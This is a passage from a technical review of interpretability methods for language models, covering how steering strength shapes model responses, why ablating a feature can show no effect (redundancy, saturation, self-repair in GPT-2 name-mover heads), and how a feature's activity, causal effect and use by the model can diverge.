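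Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, work out what happens in the limit. Later layers receive normalised inputs, so the amount they add to the running total stays bounded however large α becomes. The edit itself remains in the total and eventually outweighs the rest. The logits approach

LN(±v)Wᵀ

where v is the steering vector, LN is the final normalisation and Wᵀ is the matrix that converts activations to logits. The prompt doesn't appear in this formula, so a large enough edit reveals only which words the vector itself favours.

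### Four shapes of response

Between no effect and this limit, responses take roughly four shapes:

- steady, where the readout keeps moving in one direction as the edit grows;
- threshold, where little happens up to some size and most of the change then comes at once;
- switch, where the model changes to another coherent behaviour;
- breakdown, where the text stops making sense.

The same response can look steady when measured in log-odds and threshold-like when measured in probability. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports tests in which Llama-3.1-8B answered yes-or-no questions while researchers steered it towards a persona, such as a narcissist. The log-odds of the persona's answer changed in proportion to the steering coefficient α. If, for example, the log-odds start at −6 and rise by 2 for each unit of α, the probability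 goes from 0.002 to 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, which looks like a threshold at α = 3.

A rise followed by a fall is also ambiguous. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, steering adds αM_z to the logit of token z, where M_z measures how strongly the token goes with the target concept. The logarithm of its probability then changes at the rate

d(log p_z)/dα = M_z − M̄

where M̄ is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering shifts probability towards tokens with high M, so M̄ rises. A token gains until M̄ overtakes its own M_z, and then it loses. Suppose "fine", "happy" and "ecstatic" have M equal to 0, 1 and 2 and start with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. "Happy" peaks at 0.32 when α is 2.25 and is back down to 0.06 when α is 5, because "ecstatic" has taken over. The two words' combined probability rises throughout. An inverted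 U for one word therefore doesn't require either a second behaviour or any damage.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven real models and found such peaks there too. They also found that the loss on ordinary web text grew with the square of α near zero and levelled off for large α. Halving a small edit therefore cuts the added loss to about a quarter.

In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the expression of a whole trait rises and then falls as the edit grows, while the coherence and relevance of the answers drop steadily. The fall in expression probably does reflect damage in this case. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this by assuming that capability declines as larger edits push activations further from their natural range. To tell a switch from a breakdown, a researcher has to measure coherence separately from the behaviour of interest.

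### Reading a grid instead of one cell

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied how small chat models answer open questions about themselves. Qwen3-1.7B tends to talk about consciousness, reality and existence when asked what fascinates it. They ranked SAE features by how much more active each feature was on such answers than on other text, and labelled some features from the answers that activated them most.

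Researchers usually test a feature's label by steering the feature at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen treat this test as one cell of a grid. The rows are conditions (one feature, several features together, or a random direction) and the columns are steering coefficients, where negative values suppress a feature. They steered a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" on eight questions such as "Are you sentient?" and collected 12 answers to each question at each coefficient.

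| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Flagged by a loop detector | Word variety (unsteered = 1) | Answers free of recycled phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

Amplifying the feature to +500 reduced disclaimers, which should not happen if the feature simply promoted them. The model described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection", and introspective words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100. But 84 of the 96 answers at +500 contained recycled phrases, so on Qwen the shift from disclaimers to introspection occurred while the model's output was also breaking down.

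The result was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B, where steering a feature with a similar label at a coefficient of −200 produced a collective voice ("We could say…") in all 36 answers, compared with 5.6 per cent of answers without steering. Word variety stayed at 0.98 of normal. Of the steered answers, 61 per cent still contained a disclaimer, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the collective voice as replacing it.

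Two more Qwen features show why the whole row matters. As the coefficient on one rose from −1000 to +500, the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary rose steadily from 0 to 98.6 per cent. With the other, the share fell from 51.4 per cent at +500 to 1.4 per cent at +1000, but 88.9 per cent of the answers at +1000 were word loops or jumbled tokens, so the fall is not good evidence of another switch.

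Nobody knows how common switches are. A screen of 50 Qwen features flagged one, and its text turned out to be single words separated by commas. The screen couldn't have measured how common they are, because it was designed to detect a fall in the feature's typical vocabulary, and the disclaimer feature's own vocabulary becomes more common at +500. Qwen's text was also already degraded at the coefficients where its style changed.

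### Degraded text that passes the usual checks

The loop detector in the table flags an answer if it is shorter than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row or repeats a character 21 times in a row, so text that keeps reusing the same phrases passes. Amplifying three features together at +500 cut word variety on recipes and repair instructions to about a third of normal. Every answer recycled phrases, but the detector flagged none of them.

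Another common check measures surprise, meaning how poorly the unsteered model predicts the steered text. It can favour the wrong answers, because recycled phrases are easier to predict than a new style. The comma-separated words scored 1.3 times the normal surprise, within the limit of 2, while the contemplative answers scored 6.8 and failed. Measuring word variety catches what both checks miss, though Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose their cutoff for recycled text by inspection and did not calibrate it against human ratings.

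### Suppressing three features together

The joint row of the grid used the disclaimer feature and two others, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". Subtracting 500 units of any one feature left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Subtracting 500 units of each at once filled some of them with invented codes, such as "Vc. 100+" in a recipe for tomato soup. The joint effect is clearly not the sum of the separate effects, but the joint edit is also longer. The three directions overlap slightly and their sum is 1.91 units long, so the joint edit is about 955 units long.

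Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore compared it with edits of length 1,000, which distorted the activation by almost the same amount. A strict detector looked for placeholder text:

| Edit | Answers with placeholder text | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features together | 7 of 72 | 9.7% | 4.8–18.7% |
| One feature alone | 1 of 90 | 1.1% | 0.2–6.0% |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 | 0.25% | 0.11–0.54% |

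The contrast with random directions is clear, and most of the six random cases were false alarms, such as an ordinary abbreviation in brackets. The contrast with a single feature is less certain because the intervals overlap. Five other sets of three features, matched for length, produced no placeholder text in 360 answers, but they did a different kind of damage. The loop detector flagged between 8 and 54 per cent of their answers, compared with 4 per cent for the original three.

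On Gemma, the joint effect appeared when the features were amplified. The loop detector flagged 58.3 per cent of answers to practical prompts, compared with none when one feature was edited at the same coefficient and 1.7 per cent for random directions of matching length. On Llama-3.1-8B, the joint edit at −10 degraded 20.8 per cent of answers, and editing one feature at the same coefficient degraded none. But a one-feature edit scaled to the length of the joint edit degraded 12.5 per cent and reduced word variety just as much, so most of the joint effect on Llama may come from the size of the edit. In all three models, feature directions did more damage than random directions of similar length. For stability, this means that a value of L measured along random directions can be far too low for a feature direction.

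Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen go further and call the three features "jointly necessary for grounded composition", but their experiment doesn't establish this. Their suppression method subtracts a fixed amount at every token, whatever the feature's strength. SAE strengths can't be negative, so where a feature is weak or inactive, the edit removes more of it than was there. This probably happened on most of the recipes, because the three features ranked highly for being more active on introspective answers than on practical ones. Setting all three to zero on those prompts would be a fairer test of necessity, and it might have no effect.

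### From coffee to tea to broken text

Even a change of one unit in the steering factor can alter the result. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B with a feature labelled "references to the effects of coffee on health". Given the prompt "My favorite drink is", the model normally named a margarita. At a factor of 5 it named coffee. At 6 it named "a simple cup of hot tea" and mentioned coffee only later. At 8 it began with tea again, then became incoherent, with strings such as "coffee grind grind coffee". A tennis feature changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer at a factor of 1, and to tennis at 2. Other features had no visible effect below 10.

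These are single continuations, sampled at a moderate temperature with one random seed, so chance may account for some of the changes. The unsteered continuation of the drink prompt differs between two places in the paper, despite the fixed settings. Repeated samples at 5 and 6 would show whether tea really overtakes coffee or the two were close all along. Ronge and colleagues answer that a method meant for safety-critical use should not have failures that are this easy to find. That is a fair objection to relying on steering for control, though a handful of examples is too few to estimate how often it fails.

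### Predicting how large an edit a feature needs

Since the useful range varies so much, it would help to know it in advance. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict it from the SAE's decoder directions alone. They discarded features with almost no effect on the output, then tried coefficients from 0.25 to 20 on each remaining feature, looking for the smallest that raised the share of refusals on 100 safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points. Their main predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a feature's direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours.

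| Model and layer | Features tested | Rank correlation of crowding with coefficient needed | Never reached the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 100 | −0.29 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 100 | −0.51 | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 75 | −0.55 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 100 | −0.33 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 300 | −0.19 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 300 | −0.22 | 0% |
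| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 113 | 0.01 | 13% |

The correlations cover only features that reached the threshold. In Gemma and Llama, crowded features needed smaller edits. When Khan and colleagues used geometry to separate easy features (a coefficient of 3 or less) from hard ones, it ranked a random easy feature above a random hard one between 61 and 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Geometry could not predict the coefficient itself, and the variance it explained was close to zero in most conditions. On Qwen, crowding did not predict which responsive features needed smaller edits, and the features that never reached the threshold tended to be more crowded, the reverse of the pattern elsewhere.

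Features that never reached the threshold can still affect refusals. At layer 36 of the 9B model, refusals dropped substantially when Khan and colleagues steered the same features in the opposite direction, at a coefficient of −20. The measurements at high coefficients are also weak. The keyword test for refusals detected only 57.5 per cent of those that an independent judge found, and at a coefficient of 20 the two agreed only half the time. Khan and colleagues filtered out broken text by looking for very short answers, long runs of one token and high surprisal, so recycled phrases could also pass their filter.

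Khan and colleagues suggest that crowding helps because an edit to a crowded feature spills onto its neighbours, and if those neighbours also promote refusal, the edit reaches the threshold sooner. In support, they found that the neighbours of easy-to-steer features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as those of hard-to-steer features. However, their refusal direction was the average of the tested features' own directions, so features in a dense cluster would lie near it partly by construction. If they are right, some features are easy to steer because editing them also changes their neighbours, which means the edit does not isolate the feature well. They have not yet measured side effects.

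### What a local claim can support

None of these results contradicts stability, which covers only edits no larger than r. There is also evidence that responses can be predictable within a limited range. The model in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* predicted average behaviour at coefficients left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98. The range was −3 to 3 for one group of personas and only −1.5 to 1.5 for another in the same language model, and the pattern failed at larger coefficients. Researchers can therefore measure how far a regular response extends, but they have to do so for each behaviour. A good fit to averages doesn't guarantee a regular response on any one prompt.

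A local claim supports predictions for edit sizes between those tested. It also covers zero ablation whenever the feature's strength is below r.

We can't tell from the claim which of the four shapes comes next, and many steering results depend on edits too large for tests of small edits to cover. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, no feature reached Khan and colleagues' threshold below a coefficient of 2, so a bound tested only up to 1 would have covered none of the edits that worked. Choosing a larger r includes those edits but usually makes L less informative.

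It is also unsafe to infer a feature's effect at ordinary strengths from its effect under a large edit. Qwen adopts a contemplative voice at +500, but the stability assumption does not justify concluding that the feature promotes contemplation at the strengths it has on ordinary text. To learn that, a researcher would have to edit the feature within its natural range, where the effect may be too small to detect.

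## Why a feature that matters can show no effect

Small edits on a plateau are only one source of null results. A feature can also show no effect under full ablation, on a prompt where it is active and the model uses it. The simplest case is the OR gate

g = min(1, a + b)

with both inputs on. Removing either one leaves the readout at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. A researcher who ablates one input at a time would conclude that neither plays any part, although the readout depends on nothing else. The gradient doesn't help, because g is flat wherever a + b is above 1. In the terms that Barez and colleagues use, each input is sufficient for the readout and neither is necessary.

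### Two rocks and one bottle

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates what philosophers call overdetermination with an example from Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it. The indirect effect is based on Lewis's definition of causal dependence, and by that definition the shattering depends on neither rock.

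Hall's second version is preemption. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle a moment before Billy's would have. Mueller expects single ablations to reveal the first cause in such cases but miss the second. That holds only if the second cause would make up for only part of the loss when the first is removed. If it would make up for all of it, removing the first cause also has no effect.

Mueller argues that missing even a few causes among thousands of features is a problem because the omissions aren't random. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will miss those kinds more often, which will bias the resulting account of the model. Mueller also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several causes of one effect often just add up, in which case ablating any one of them produces a measurable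 change.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that a change in behaviour after an edit can be evidence that a component has a role, even if finding no change is not evidence that it has none. This is true however often components that matter show no effect.

### Information in several places

Feature splitting can produce an OR gate. Suppose three features each carry one unit of a concept, and a later neuron computes min(1, total). Removing any one feature leaves a total of 2, so the neuron still outputs 1.

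Splitting a concept across several features can also hide it, even when the features don't interact. If five features each contribute 0.05 to the readout and the study counts only effects of at least 0.1, it will discard all five, although together they contribute 0.25. Unlike the members of an OR gate, these features would show up in a more sensitive experiment. Comparisons between dictionaries also have to allow for splitting. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies an image model, tries to reproduce the ablation of one feature with up to eight features from another SAE, because a one-to-one match would miss cases where the other SAE splits that feature into several.

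The same information may also be present at several token positions. Suppose an attention head collects it from wherever it occurs, giving a score of 5 to each token that carries it and 0 to every other token. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score and add up to 1. With two carriers among 22 tokens, the carriers together receive

2e⁵ / (2e⁵ + 20) = 0.94

of the weight. If the researcher ablates the feature at one of them, the other still receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 21) = 0.88. Editing one position therefore costs the head 0.06 of what it collects, while editing both costs all 0.94. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem in the "Turkish" example by ablating each feature at every position except the first.

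An edit can also miss the position where a feature has its effect. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found SAE features in Gemma 3 4B that make the model drop an assigned character and speak as an AI assistant. When they steered these features partway through a conversation, the model switched to the assistant only if the steering covered at least part of a later user turn. Steering only the model's replies would have made the features seem irrelevant to the switch.

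### Saturation

When either of two features is enough to push a quantity close to its maximum, removing just one has little effect. Suppose the log-odds of an answer are −4 + 8a + 8b, where a and b are 1 when the corresponding feature is on and 0 when it is off. With both features on, the log-odds are 12 and the probability is almost exactly 1. Removing one feature lowers the log-odds to 4 and the probability by only 0.018, to 0.982. Removing both lowers the log-odds to −4 and the probability by 0.982, to 0.018. The features therefore look redundant when the effect is measured in probability, but not in log-odds, where each removal subtracts 8.

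Changing the readout works here because the ceiling is at the output. In Mueller's version, the ceiling is inside the network, where either of two neurons alone excites a third almost to its maximum. No measure of the final output can then recover their separate contributions, but measuring the third neuron's input would.

### Averages and readouts that hide the effect

When a model judges statements true or false, the readout might be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. A feature that always adds 1 to the logit of "true" then raises the readout by 1 on true statements and lowers it by 1 on false ones, so its average effect over a balanced set is zero. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) used this task and guarded against the problem by counting a neuron as central only if it supported the right answer on both true and false statements.

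Averaging the absolute effects also prevents opposite signs from cancelling, but it counts noise as part of the effect. If an irrelevant feature's measured effect fluctuates between −0.1 and 0.1, its average absolute effect will be well above zero, so the researcher needs to compare a feature's score with the score an irrelevant feature would get.

A feature that matters can also show no effect because the readout is too far from it. Marks and colleagues mapped the SAE features that Pythia-70M uses to continue a numbered list with "4", judging each feature by its effect on the output. Their map included a layer-3 feature for succession but showed no inputs to it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the readout and found a chain that the first search had missed, running from features for particular numbers in layer 0, through features for sequences of numbers in layer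 1, to features for increasing sequences in layer 2.

The drawback of the closer readout is that keeping every feature with a local effect soon leaves a study with too many features to explain anything. Mueller's search, for example, also found features for numbered citations, which may reflect the texts used in the search more than how the model counts.

### Opposing effects that cancel

In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because without it there would have been no danger. The boulder both threatens the hiker and causes the hiker to duck, and these two effects on survival cancel.

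A feature can also show no overall effect because its effects along two routes cancel. To see either effect, the researcher has to block one route while leaving the other open.

Joint ablation fails when two separate components cancel each other. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, where two components push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing either one changes the output, but removing both does not. A researcher who tested only the pair would discard two components that single ablations would have found, so researchers need to run single ablations as well as joint ones.

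### How self-repair came to light

Self-repair is the tendency of later parts of a network to make up for a part that a researcher has removed. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gave an early description of it in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found attention heads, which they called name movers, that copy the remaining name to the output. They also found negative name movers, which make the correct name less likely, and backup name movers, which normally do little of the copying but take over when the main heads are removed.

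In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with every other layer held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because later layers lose an input they rely on.

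Two responses explained the gap. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late multilayer perceptrons, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 learned backups because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so it can't be the whole explanation.

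The second response is cancellation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. An early component adds x to a logit, and a later one responds by adding −0.7x, leaving 0.3x. Ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. It looks as if the network has repaired 0.7x of the damage, but the later component has only stopped subtracting 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found sparse sets of neurons that do it.

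They also attribute part of self-repair to normalisation. Removing a large contribution shortens the activation vector, so normalisation scales up what remains, including any other signals that favour the answer.

### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of what looks like repair is already there before anyone removes anything. In their true-or-false task, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the verdict in each of four chat models. They set these core neurons to a series of values and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed. The dose λ is 1 at the core neuron's normal value, −1 at its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between. Between −1 and 1, a later component r contributed roughly

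E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

where own_r is a constant for each kind of statement. The slope γ_r was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components, and for 52 of those it was negative, so they contributed more to the right answer as the core's signal weakened.

A component that switched on only after the core failed would give a flat line followed by a jump. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the response at two held-out doses, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this shows a smooth response but doesn't rule out other smooth curves. They tested only one kind of question at one token position.

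Their scale also shows a problem with zero ablation. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. The neutral value is 2, so setting the neuron to zero takes it past the "false" value, to a dose of −2. An intervention that looks like removal therefore pushes the neuron strongly in the opposite direction, and later components respond to that push. The same would happen with an SAE feature that has strength 3 on one prompt and 1 on the other.

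### Removing the primary and backup heads together

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurement of hidden redundancy in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, again using the name movers in GPT-2 small. They measured the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, which averaged 2.57 in the intact model. They set the outputs of three primary and eight backup name movers to zero, separately and in groups.

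| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads lowered the readout by nearly twice the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, while for random sets of the same size the effects were roughly additive. There is no sign of this excess within each group, so the redundancy is between the primary heads and the backup heads. This redundancy is far from a perfect OR gate, since removing single heads has small effects and a margin of 1.27 remains when all eleven are removed.

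Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group contributed directly to the readout. Before the ablation, the primaries contributed 2.52, the backups 0.57 and the other 133 heads −0.77. After it, the backups contributed 1.68 and the other heads 0.39. These are increases of 1.11 and 1.16, so heads outside the documented backup group did about half of the compensating. Some of their share probably comes from negative name movers that had less to suppress once the primaries were gone, which would be another case of anti-erasure.

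To test whether the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the primaries and held the backups at their original outputs. The readout fell by a further 0.57. Doing the same with eight random heads instead lowered it by a further 0.27 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.37, so this test alone is weak evidence that the backups are special.

Their method for finding backups, CoAx, measures how much a head's ablation effect grows once the primary heads are removed. It ranked a random documented backup above a random other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for single ablation. Part of that advantage might come from the labels, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. But on a second set of five heads, chosen without removing anything, CoAx scored 98 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for single ablation.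 It was less successful in twelve tests with different groups of heads and prompts, where its rank correlation with the measured repair averaged only 0.12.

Gong and colleagues also prove that the failure of single ablations is not a matter of poor measurement. In their example, the amount of some signal in the output is

q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 if the primary path is present and b is 1 if the backup is. With q = 1, the backup's term vanishes. Its ablation effect and its gradient are both zero, exactly like those of a component that the output ignores, and the two can have the same activation as well. No score that uses only these facts about the intact model can tell them apart.

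Real backups are less extreme. When Gong and colleagues weakened the primaries in four equal steps, the average effect of ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. That is very nearly a straight line, and it fits Ahmad and colleagues' account better than the image of dormant heads waking up. (An average over eight heads could still conceal separate switches at different points.)

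### Whether SAE features have backups

All of this concerns attention heads, layers and neurons. McGrath and colleagues left open whether features show the same effect, and the evidence since then is limited.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports large effects from ablating small groups of features together. In one case, removing nine features at the last prompt position lowered accuracy on a task from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing similarly active random features left it at 93.6 per cent on average. This shows that the group matters, but without results from ablating each of the nine features separately, we can't tell whether any of them would have looked unimportant alone.

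*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in a video model, removing the 50 most important features of a standard SAE lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 19.1 to 16.3 per cent. The paper interprets this as moderate redundancy, but many small, additive contributions would give the same result. Removing 100 features lowered accuracy less than removing 50, which is better evidence of cancellation than of redundancy. The paper attributes this partial recovery to features that the classifier weights in opposite directions.

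Ahmad and colleagues' neurons come closer to being backups for one another. In models with two core neurons, slightly weakening both changed the later components by more than the sum of the separate changes. When only one was edited, the other still carried some of the signal. By contrast, Kendiukhov found almost no super-additive effects in Geneformer, but nothing suggested that the features he chose were backups for one another.

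The missing experiment would produce a version of the table above for SAE features in a language model. It would have to ablate features in later layers too, because jointly ablating features in only one layer leaves later backups in place.

### What "important" should mean

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes importance as an "aggregation of causal effects" and concedes that there may be no way to prove one aggregation correct. When causes are redundant, the choice decides the answer. Three definitions are common or natural:

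- the loss from removing the feature while everything else is present;
- the loss from removing it after its backups have gone;
- its average effect over subsets of the other features.

The table applies them to one input of an OR gate, one input of an AND gate, and the two groups of heads in GPT-2 small. For the heads, the second and third rows follow from Gong and colleagues' joint effects, with each group treated as a single component.

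| Definition | OR input | AND input | Primary heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else present | 0 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Other input or group removed | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Average of the two | ½ | ½ | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The first definition suits a researcher who wants to know what happens if one feature disappears from an otherwise intact model. Most ablation studies use this definition, usually without naming it. It assigns zero to both inputs of the OR gate.

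The second definition detects both inputs, but the researcher first has to know what counts as a backup. The scores also add up to 2, although the gate's output is only 1, so they can't be read as shares of the behaviour. For the AND gate, the second definition gives zero, because removing one input already reduces the output to 0 and removing the other changes nothing. It therefore works better as a supplement to the first definition than as a replacement.

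Averaging an input's effect over subsets of the other inputs avoids zeros in both cases, but it gives OR and AND inputs the same score. With more than two inputs, the score also depends on how the researcher weights the subsets. In an OR gate with three inputs, one input makes a difference only when the other two are absent. If each of the others is independently present half the time, the input scores ¼. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages over every order in which the inputs could be added. It gives each input ⅓, because each comes first in a third of the orders, and these scores add up to the full output of 1, unlike the scores of ¼.

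Bushnaq and colleagues use a stricter rule in their work on splitting a model's weights into parts. A set of parts counts as unimportant on an input only if removing any combination of them, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. On the OR gate, either input may be unimportant, but not both, which correctly reflects that one of them is needed without specifying which. Both members of the cancelling pair count as important, because removing either one alone changes the output. Checking every combination is impossible in practice, so they search for the most damaging one. In their small language model, the parts labelled unimportant held up fairly well against a 20-step search but failed badly against a 160-step one, though they argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

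None of these rules can separate overdetermination from preemption. The formulas q + (1 − q)b and min(1, q + b) give the same output for every combination of present and absent inputs, even though the backup contributes nothing in the first while the primary is present, and the two inputs have identical roles in the second. In GPT-2 small, the primary and backup groups of heads score almost the same on all three definitions in the table, yet in the intact model the primaries write more than four times as much of the answer directly to the output. To tell which group the model is using on an ordinary prompt, a researcher has to examine the internals of the unedited run as well as the effects of edits.

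## When a feature's activity, its effect and its use by the model come apart

Researchers make three different claims about features. A feature is active when a concept is present, editing it changes the output, or the model relies on it when nobody is editing anything. It is tempting to treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the next. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a tiny network that shows why this fails. It takes a number x, computes three hidden units

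h = (h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)

and outputs 0·h_1 + 2·h_2 + 1·h_3, which equals x.

The first unit always matches the input, so its activity is perfectly informative, but its output weight is zero and editing it does nothing. The second unit has a strong effect, since setting it to 1 raises the output by 2. But it is 0 on every input, so the network never uses it. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. (A model can also use a feature whose removal has no effect, if a backup makes up for it.)

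### Features that match a concept but do nothing

Some SAE evaluations count a concept as recovered if some decoder direction points the same way as the concept's own, without even checking the feature's activity. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this criterion in a toy model that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained a good TopK SAE and a deliberately poor one on the model's activations, matched each of the 22 features to the SAE feature with the closest direction (ignoring sign), and ablated the match.

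In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matches were inert, compared with 2 of 22 in the good one. According to the abstract, all 17 passed the usual bar for recovery, a cosine of at least 0.90, but the detailed results show only one that did. A later run with stricter numerical settings gives a fairer estimate. In the poor SAE, 18 matches passed the bar and 3 of those were inert. In the good SAE, all 22 passed and 2 were inert.

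An inert match here is one where the SAE feature was never active when the true feature was present, so ablating it removed nothing. In the later run, every inert match came from a pair of true features pointing in opposite directions along one line. The SAE learned a single direction for both, and because its strengths can't be negative, it responded to only one of them. Yet one such SAE feature still had an effect when forced to a negative strength, which the encoder never produces. This raised the output for the other true feature in the pair 310 times as much as it moved the rest on average. In GPT-2, only 7 of 83 concepts met a looser criterion and one of those was inert, which is too few to estimate a rate.

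*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) has a better example of a feature that is active but has no effect. The models were small transformers trained on artificial languages, including one of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its operands. To write a valid string, the model has to keep track of how many more expressions it needs. One SAE feature was active exactly when the model needed one more expression.

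Menon and colleagues fixed this feature at its largest observed value, at zero and at the negative of that largest value. If the model used the feature as a counter, a high value should have made the model stop after one more expression. But on four example prompts that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, the model wrote the right number every time. Fixing a feature for adjectives likewise had essentially no effect on which parts of speech the model wrote or how often its sentences were grammatical.

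Menon and colleagues conclude that the counter feature is only correlated with the count. They may be right, but more than 99 per cent of the model's strings are valid, so the model must store the count somewhere. If it stores several copies, this feature could be one of them.

### Input features and output features

A feature may also have an effect you wouldn't expect from its activity. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which push the model towards particular words. They score each feature on both roles, starting from the 20 tokens its decoder direction would favour if it were passed directly to the model's output layer.

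The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked token from the list. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, the score is the increase in

(1 − r/V) p

compared with the unedited run.

A feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model responded to the word "primary" and scored 0.82 for input but almost zero for output. Moderate steering had no recognisable effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 scored 0 for input and 0.81 for output, and steering with it produced coherent sentences about hair. Few features scored highly on both. Input scores were high in the first half of the network and output scores were high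 in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both.

Features with high output scores were better for steering. Keeping only those above 0.9 roughly doubled the number of related words in the generated text, though part of that gain is expected because the output score and the word count use the same list of tokens. On a separate benchmark, AxBench, filtering raised the scores of Arad and colleagues' features from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another, or by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The filtered scores were about 2.9 and 3.4 times the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench had reported for SAEs, but filtering explains only part of that difference, since the unfiltered features also scored above the reported values.

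A feature with a low output score can still be important. The "primary" feature may well carry information about the previous word to later layers, which would affect the output in a way the score doesn't measure. Nor does a high output score show that the model uses the feature, because the test amplifies the feature by ten times the strongest activation on the prompt.

Even a feature the model probably uses may not push the output in a consistent direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* measures this consistency by removing one feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active and recording the change in every logit. This gives one list of changes per context, and the measure is the average cosine between the lists. If a feature helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt, removing it might lower the logit of "apple" in one context and of "car" in another.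 If no other logits change, those two effects have a cosine of zero, although the feature mattered both times.

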